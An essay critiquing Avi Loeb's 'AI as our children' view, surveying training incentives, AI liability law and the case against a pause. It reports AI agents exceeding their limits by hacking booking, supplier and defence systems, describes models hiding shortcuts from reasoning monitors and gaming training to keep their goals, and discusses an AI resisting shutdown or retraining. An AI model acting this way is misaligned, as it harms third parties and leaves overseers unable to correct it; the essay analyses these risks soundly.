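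Gopnik doesn't think we are anywhere near raising AI systems as if they were human. She prefers to see them as a complement to people, like a pocket calculator, and says they need norms and regulations like those that made household electricity safe. She also told the John Templeton Foundation that the familiar story of a super-intelligent agent taking over the world doesn't capture what current systems do. Loeb's AI child is friendlier, but he also assumes that AI is an agent. That assumption has become more reasonable now that AI systems can carry out long jobs on their own, though being able to do a day's programming doesn't make a machine much like a child.

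The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, goes further than Loeb. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that AI systems are literally our descendants. He defines "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, which he says is now mostly culture in humans. In his view, we are giving AI our culture, including love, music, law and liberty, and AI will pass it on to the systems it helps to build. Since natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, Hanson considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AI systems because they are strange. He describes the aligned AI demanded by people who worry about the technology as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

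Loeb also writes of enslavement, but he hopes AI systems will cooperate with people in "mutual respect", as "equal partners in human society". Hanson wants them free to choose what they will become, and his argument would hold even if they had no further use for us. That argument has two weak points. First, natural selection is no guide to what people should want, and people who hope to be alive in 30 years have a good reason to care whether their AI descendants will let them live. Second, AI systems may not inherit their trainers' values, as Soares objects.

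Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern AI, reverses the roles. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) traces his idea to a speech in August 2025, in which he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would look after us as a mother looks after her child. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, but Hinton is at least right that humans will be the weaker party if AI becomes superhuman. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* discusses the work of Brian Christian, a writer on alignment who also expects the roles to reverse and worries that AI caretakers could make us passive by spoiling us.

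The same reversal could undermine Loeb's carrot and stick. In Information Matters' *Lessons from Parenting to Build Better AI* (2024), the parent of a "tweenager" admits that authority and a "financial carrot" will give little control over the children once they have jobs. Society can still influence those children as adults because it is much stronger than any one of them. Loeb gives no reason to expect that society will always be stronger than its AI systems.

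### Rewards and punishments in training

Loeb treats education and incentives as separate stages, the first for young AI systems and the second for mature ones. During training, however, they are the same process, because a program uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, which changes what the model is inclined to do next time. An employee may look forward to a bonus, but earning it leaves her character much as it was. After training, an incentive works only if the system wants what is offered, and Loeb doesn't say what an AI system would want.

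Punishment can teach a model to hide bad behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as faking a result instead of working it out. If a developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

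A child who gets into trouble for admitting that he took a biscuit may learn to stop admitting it. The parenting analogy holds up well here, because an AI system may also learn to hide what it has done. Punishment can still work if it follows the act rather than the confession, but that requires another way of finding out about the act. Loeb's plan also requires judging when an AI system has grown up, which is hard because a system that has learned to keep quiet may look as mature as one that has learned to behave well.

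A model that understood how rewards change it would be harder still to teach. It could behave in training in whatever way kept its current goals intact, and its teachers would then be unable to correct those goals. This might reassure Loeb if the goals were good, as parents are usually pleased when a teenager resists a bad influence, but the model would protect bad goals just as well. If teaching by reward gets harder as the pupil learns how the teaching works, the early years that Loeb emphasises become even more important.

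### Equal partners, or a pig in lipstick

Loeb's call for respect is similar to Degroot's argument in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026) that humanity and AI should each align with the other's needs. Loeb's own position has become less clear. In 2023 he objected to giving AI systems a lower status, but in the remark that Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wants humans to "maintain superiority". If that means keeping authority over AI, it contradicts the parenting essay, because parents who keep authority over their adult children haven't let go of them.

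His lipstick remark of early 2026, aimed at people who liken AI to the human mind, is also hard to reconcile with his pride in AI children. The two may be compatible, because in 2023 he was asking for respect for future systems, and in 2026 he was complaining about people who rely on the chatbots of the time. Respect also doesn't require admiration, since we owe it even to people whose minds we find dull.

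The first defence conflicts with his own numbers. By 2024 he thought that chatbots had nearly as many connections as the brain, so by 2026 the systems he was disparaging should have been close to deserving respect, if not already there. The second doesn't work because he based respect on likeness to us, in the number of connections and in machines "made in the image of humans", rather than on something like the capacity to suffer. Both statements can be true, but the later one undermines most of the reason he gave for the earlier one.

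## Loeb's proposals on law, and his case against a pause

In his April 2023 essay for The Debrief, Loeb calls for a new legal system that would hold AI systems responsible for their actions once they develop abilities beyond "those provided by their manufacturers or providers". He compares this change to a child outgrowing its parents' custody, so presumably the manufacturers or providers would be responsible until then. The law would reward good behaviour as well as punish bad. He hopes scholars in the humanities will design it, and complains that universities mostly teach AI as programming.

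He says in the essay that he had argued for this before. He had published "Will Future AI Systems be Legally Liable?" in March 2023, and "Who Should Be Held Legally Liable to Unpredictable AI?" followed in January 2024.

The rule needs a dividing line, which would be hard to find. Children come of age on a known date, but developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. If the abilities a maker "provided" include everything that training produced, a model might never exceed them. If they include only what the maker intended, most models already exceed them at release. Loeb doesn't say which he means, and a company facing a large claim would argue for the second reading.

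### Who pays when an AI agent does damage

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class.

Suppose something similar happens with more money at stake. A wholesaler asks its AI agent to get part of a sold-out shipment of components. The agent breaks into the supplier's computers and cancels a factory's order. The factory stands idle as a result and loses $10 million. Nobody told the agent to break in. The agent's developer had run all the usual safety tests, and the wholesaler had followed the instructions.

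In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI. They would have to pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful, whereas ordinary negligence law requires a victim to prove carelessness.

| Rule | Who pays the factory |
|---|---|
| Loeb's, if the agent has outgrown its maker | The agent, which has no money |
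| Loeb's, if it hasn't | Probably the developer or provider |
| Negligence | Probably nobody, so the factory bears the loss |
| Weil's strict liability | The developer |

The factory would probably lose a negligence case because courts ask narrow questions. As Weil explains, if he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. Likewise, it would ask whether the developer had skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the break-in, but probably not whether the developer should have released an agent it didn't fully understand.

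According to *How Should AI Liability Work?*, another obstacle is that American law on compensation mostly deals with harm in the physical world, and lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. Developers also disclaim liability in their terms of service, though this wouldn't affect the factory, which never agreed to those terms.

Weil would have courts treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. He argues that developers know their systems better than any regulator does, and that the best way to get them to use that knowledge is to make them pay for the harm they cause. He doesn't think this would hold back useful AI, since liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits. This is too optimistic, because customers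 and the public get part of the benefit, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm might therefore withhold some systems worth having.

Even so, his rule puts pressure on someone who can prevent the harm. Loeb's would remove that pressure just as the system became hardest to predict, because the company would no longer be responsible for it. The company would also have a reason to reach that point sooner.

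### Disasters too large to pay for

Strict liability does not deter catastrophes well, because a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has compensated their families. Beyond a certain point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster could be. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have gone much worse. The case of the agent that broke into the supplier's computers might qualify, since no one had asked it to do so.

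Whether this works depends on how often such warnings occur:

largest disaster covered = warnings per disaster × most a developer can pay

If a developer can pay $10 billion and there are 1,000 warnings for every disaster, punitive damages can cover a disaster costing $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. With only ten warnings per disaster, they can cover at most $100 billion. Weil accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they approve drugs.

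The punitive damages would also be unusually large by court standards. In the first example, the developer would owe $10 billion for a factory's loss of $10 million, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, so judges would have to rethink that limit before Weil's plan could do much about the largest risks.

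Weil also admits that nobody could sue over harms with no clear victim, such as AI-generated misinformation. This matters for Loeb because his main fear is manipulation. If a chatbot drives someone to violence, the victims may be able to sue, but nobody could sue because the public had slowly come to believe false things.

### Current law

No court could apply Loeb's rule today. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties only on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so they have no legal duties to follow. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI agent has to sue a human being or a company.

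*Whodunit?* (2026), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, finds no uniform American framework for deciding who should be held responsible when AI causes harm. Congress has moved slowly, according to Axios, so victims mostly rely on laws that predate AI. The AI LEAD Act, a proposal in Congress, would treat AI systems as products. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill's supporters expect it to make companies think about safety while designing a system, but opponents fear that unclear liability would deter start-ups.

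In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making some machines "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage, but the idea never became EU law. A 2024 EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like the factory's.

### Can an AI system pay?

Making an AI system liable does little to help the factory if the system owns nothing. Scholars have raised this objection for years. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) mentions the fear that legal personhood for machines would create "unaccountable" persons, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses whether manufacturers could use such persons to shield themselves. A developer could blame an agent with no assets, delete it and release another.

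The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein offer a possible answer, which is to give sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Salib explained their proposal on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, in the episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). AI systems are currently property themselves, so if one had money in a digital wallet, Salib said, the company that owned the system would own the money too. A system with its own property could pay the factory, and would have something to lose by breaking in.

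Compensation isn't their main purpose, however. They want to prevent a war. They imagine an AI system whose goals differ somewhat from ours, and which therefore has a reason to resist being switched off or retrained. People know this, which gives them a reason to strike first. Some made-up numbers show the problem (the first in each pair is the humans' payoff, the second the AI system's):

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
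|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A treaty wouldn't help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a war. But courts can enforce small, ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for medical research. Suppose peaceful trade gives each side a payoff of 3 every year, while a successful attack gives a payoff of 5 once and ends the trade. Two years of trade are then worth more than an attack, so each side does better by keeping the peace, as long as it expects the other to do the same.

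This is a better version of Loeb's claim that intelligent beings rebel when others suppress their freedom, because it assumes only that an AI system has goals and can plan. Salib accepts that the argument doesn't apply to systems too weak to threaten anyone, or to ones so strong that they could win a war with few losses and had little to gain from trade. Loeb's hope for mutual respect has the same weakness, but he doesn't discuss it.

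Rights would also restrict developers. Salib agreed with his interviewer that if an AI system could refuse further changes to its parameters, developers might have to stop training it once it qualified for rights, which would limit its abilities. Loeb wants to keep the option of retraining dangerous systems, and he opposes a pause in training. But a law that took AI systems' freedom as seriously as he recommends could remove that option and bring about something like a pause.

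### Which AI system did it?

Loeb writes as if each AI system were one child, but an AI system, unlike a child, can copy itself and delete the copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a family's internet connection. The copies call in other companies' models, and some part of this swarm breaks into a defence contractor's network and connects the house to it. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the agents no longer exist, and no one can tell which agent was to blame.

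Arbel and his colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be taken to court. Every legally binding act would need the company's digital certificate, so investigators could trace the act to the company and its human owners. The owners would answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and the company's own assets would also be at risk.

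This also fills a gap in Loeb's plan for rewards and punishments, since he doesn't say what an AI system would want. Arbel and colleagues argue that a system with almost any goal needs money, energy and computing power to pursue it, so a fine would matter to it whether or not it cared about the law. The systems in charge of an A-corp would also have a reason to keep control away from agents that might waste its money or get it into trouble.

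They don't think that holding people liable is enough, because people can't watch every decision an agent makes. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage, the law can punish the employee, and also Wal-Mart if the company was at fault. Drexel University's *Q+A* (2025) takes the opposite view, that there is always a human whom liability can motivate. Both views have merit, and lawmakers could combine them. An A-corp with $1,000 in the bank would be no more use to the factory than a penniless agent, but lawmakers could require it to hold insurance, as drivers must, and keep the developer liable for the rest. Loeb's image of a child leaving home suggests that responsibility passes from the maker to the machine, but his proposal would be much safer if the maker remained responsible too.

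Others want to rule out AI personhood altogether. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) cites efforts to deny AI systems personhood, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for banning it. One practical concern is recalls. A carmaker can recall a defective model, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* notes that if AI products were persons with fundamental rights, a recall would have to respect those rights.

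### Why Loeb rejects a pause

Loeb presents his legal system as an alternative to the pause that the 2023 open letter called for. He gives four reasons to doubt that forcing AI development to slow down would work:

- The financial and technical barriers to progress are low.
- The commercial and practical benefits are high.
- Governments would continue in secret, for national security and political control.
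- AI doesn't depend on anything like the nuclear materials that bomb-makers could get only with a government's support.

The last is the easiest to test. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that large amounts of computing power are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, "like enriched uranium". Only one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. A government that wanted to limit AI training would need the cooperation of a handful of large companies.

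Aguirre thinks chips would be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build the controls in. A chip could stop working unless it received a new licence after a set amount of computing. It could connect only to chips in an approved group, which would keep anyone from assembling enough of them for a giant training run. Its response time could also show roughly where it was. If a chip answers a signal within two milliseconds, the signal and reply can have travelled at most 600 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

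So Loeb was wrong that AI has no scarce ingredient, and wrong about the cost of working at the frontier, where companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But he has a better case about systems that are a few years old. Aguirre cites estimates that the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, while hardware for the same work became about 30% cheaper each year. If both trends held for the most capable models, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $2 million in five years. Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit on computing wouldn't stay useful for long at that rate. Controls on chips could delay dangerous AI, but governments would have to keep tightening them and would eventually be regulating ordinary computers.

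Secret government programmes are a more serious difficulty. They need chips too, so chip controls could reveal them, but a government that controls the licences can give itself one. Aguirre answers that the United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence was too dangerous to build, then agree on ways to check on each other. That is possible, though much harder than persuading a few companies. Loeb's own plan handles secret programmes no better. Weil notes that the law generally shields governments from liability and that officials respond more to politics than to money, so a system of legal rewards and penalties would do little to restrain a secret military AI.

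### The call for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026, MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026) reported that the heads of America's top AI companies were calling for a global slowdown, after two AI researchers warned that the technology could end humanity.

The people who stood to gain most from AI were asking, at least in public, to slow down. But they asked for a global slowdown, which suggests that none of them wanted to stop while rivals carried on. So the high rewards Loeb points to may well keep a single company from pausing alone, as he would expect. They are a weaker objection to the 2023 letter, which asked every laboratory to stop at once.

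The call does not support his other three reasons. It leaves open whether governments could enforce a limit on chips and whether secret programmes would evade it.

Delaying dangerous AI even slightly can also be worthwhile. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that current models can hack into companies but can't yet do things like disable the power grid of the northeastern United States, so a pause now could give people time to develop better safeguards. Loeb judges a pause by whether it would stop AI, but supporters of a pause mostly want time to prepare.

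### Has Loeb called for government oversight?

Loeb isn't known to have asked for a regulator, a licensing system or mandatory safety tests for AI. The closest thing is a segment of his interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Avi Loeb on 'Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures*. The segment is about why the world needs a select group of scientists to advise on threats to civilization and human survival. It follows a discussion of contact with alien life, and an advisory group would have no power to stop anyone. On February 8, 2026, Loeb listed an essay called "How to Mitigate Global Concerns of Doomers", but the title doesn't show that he supports any particular policy.

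Loeb accepts some government involvement, since legislatures would have to create his legal system and courts would have to run it. But in 2023 he rejected a moratorium on training and "imposing more control over AI systems".
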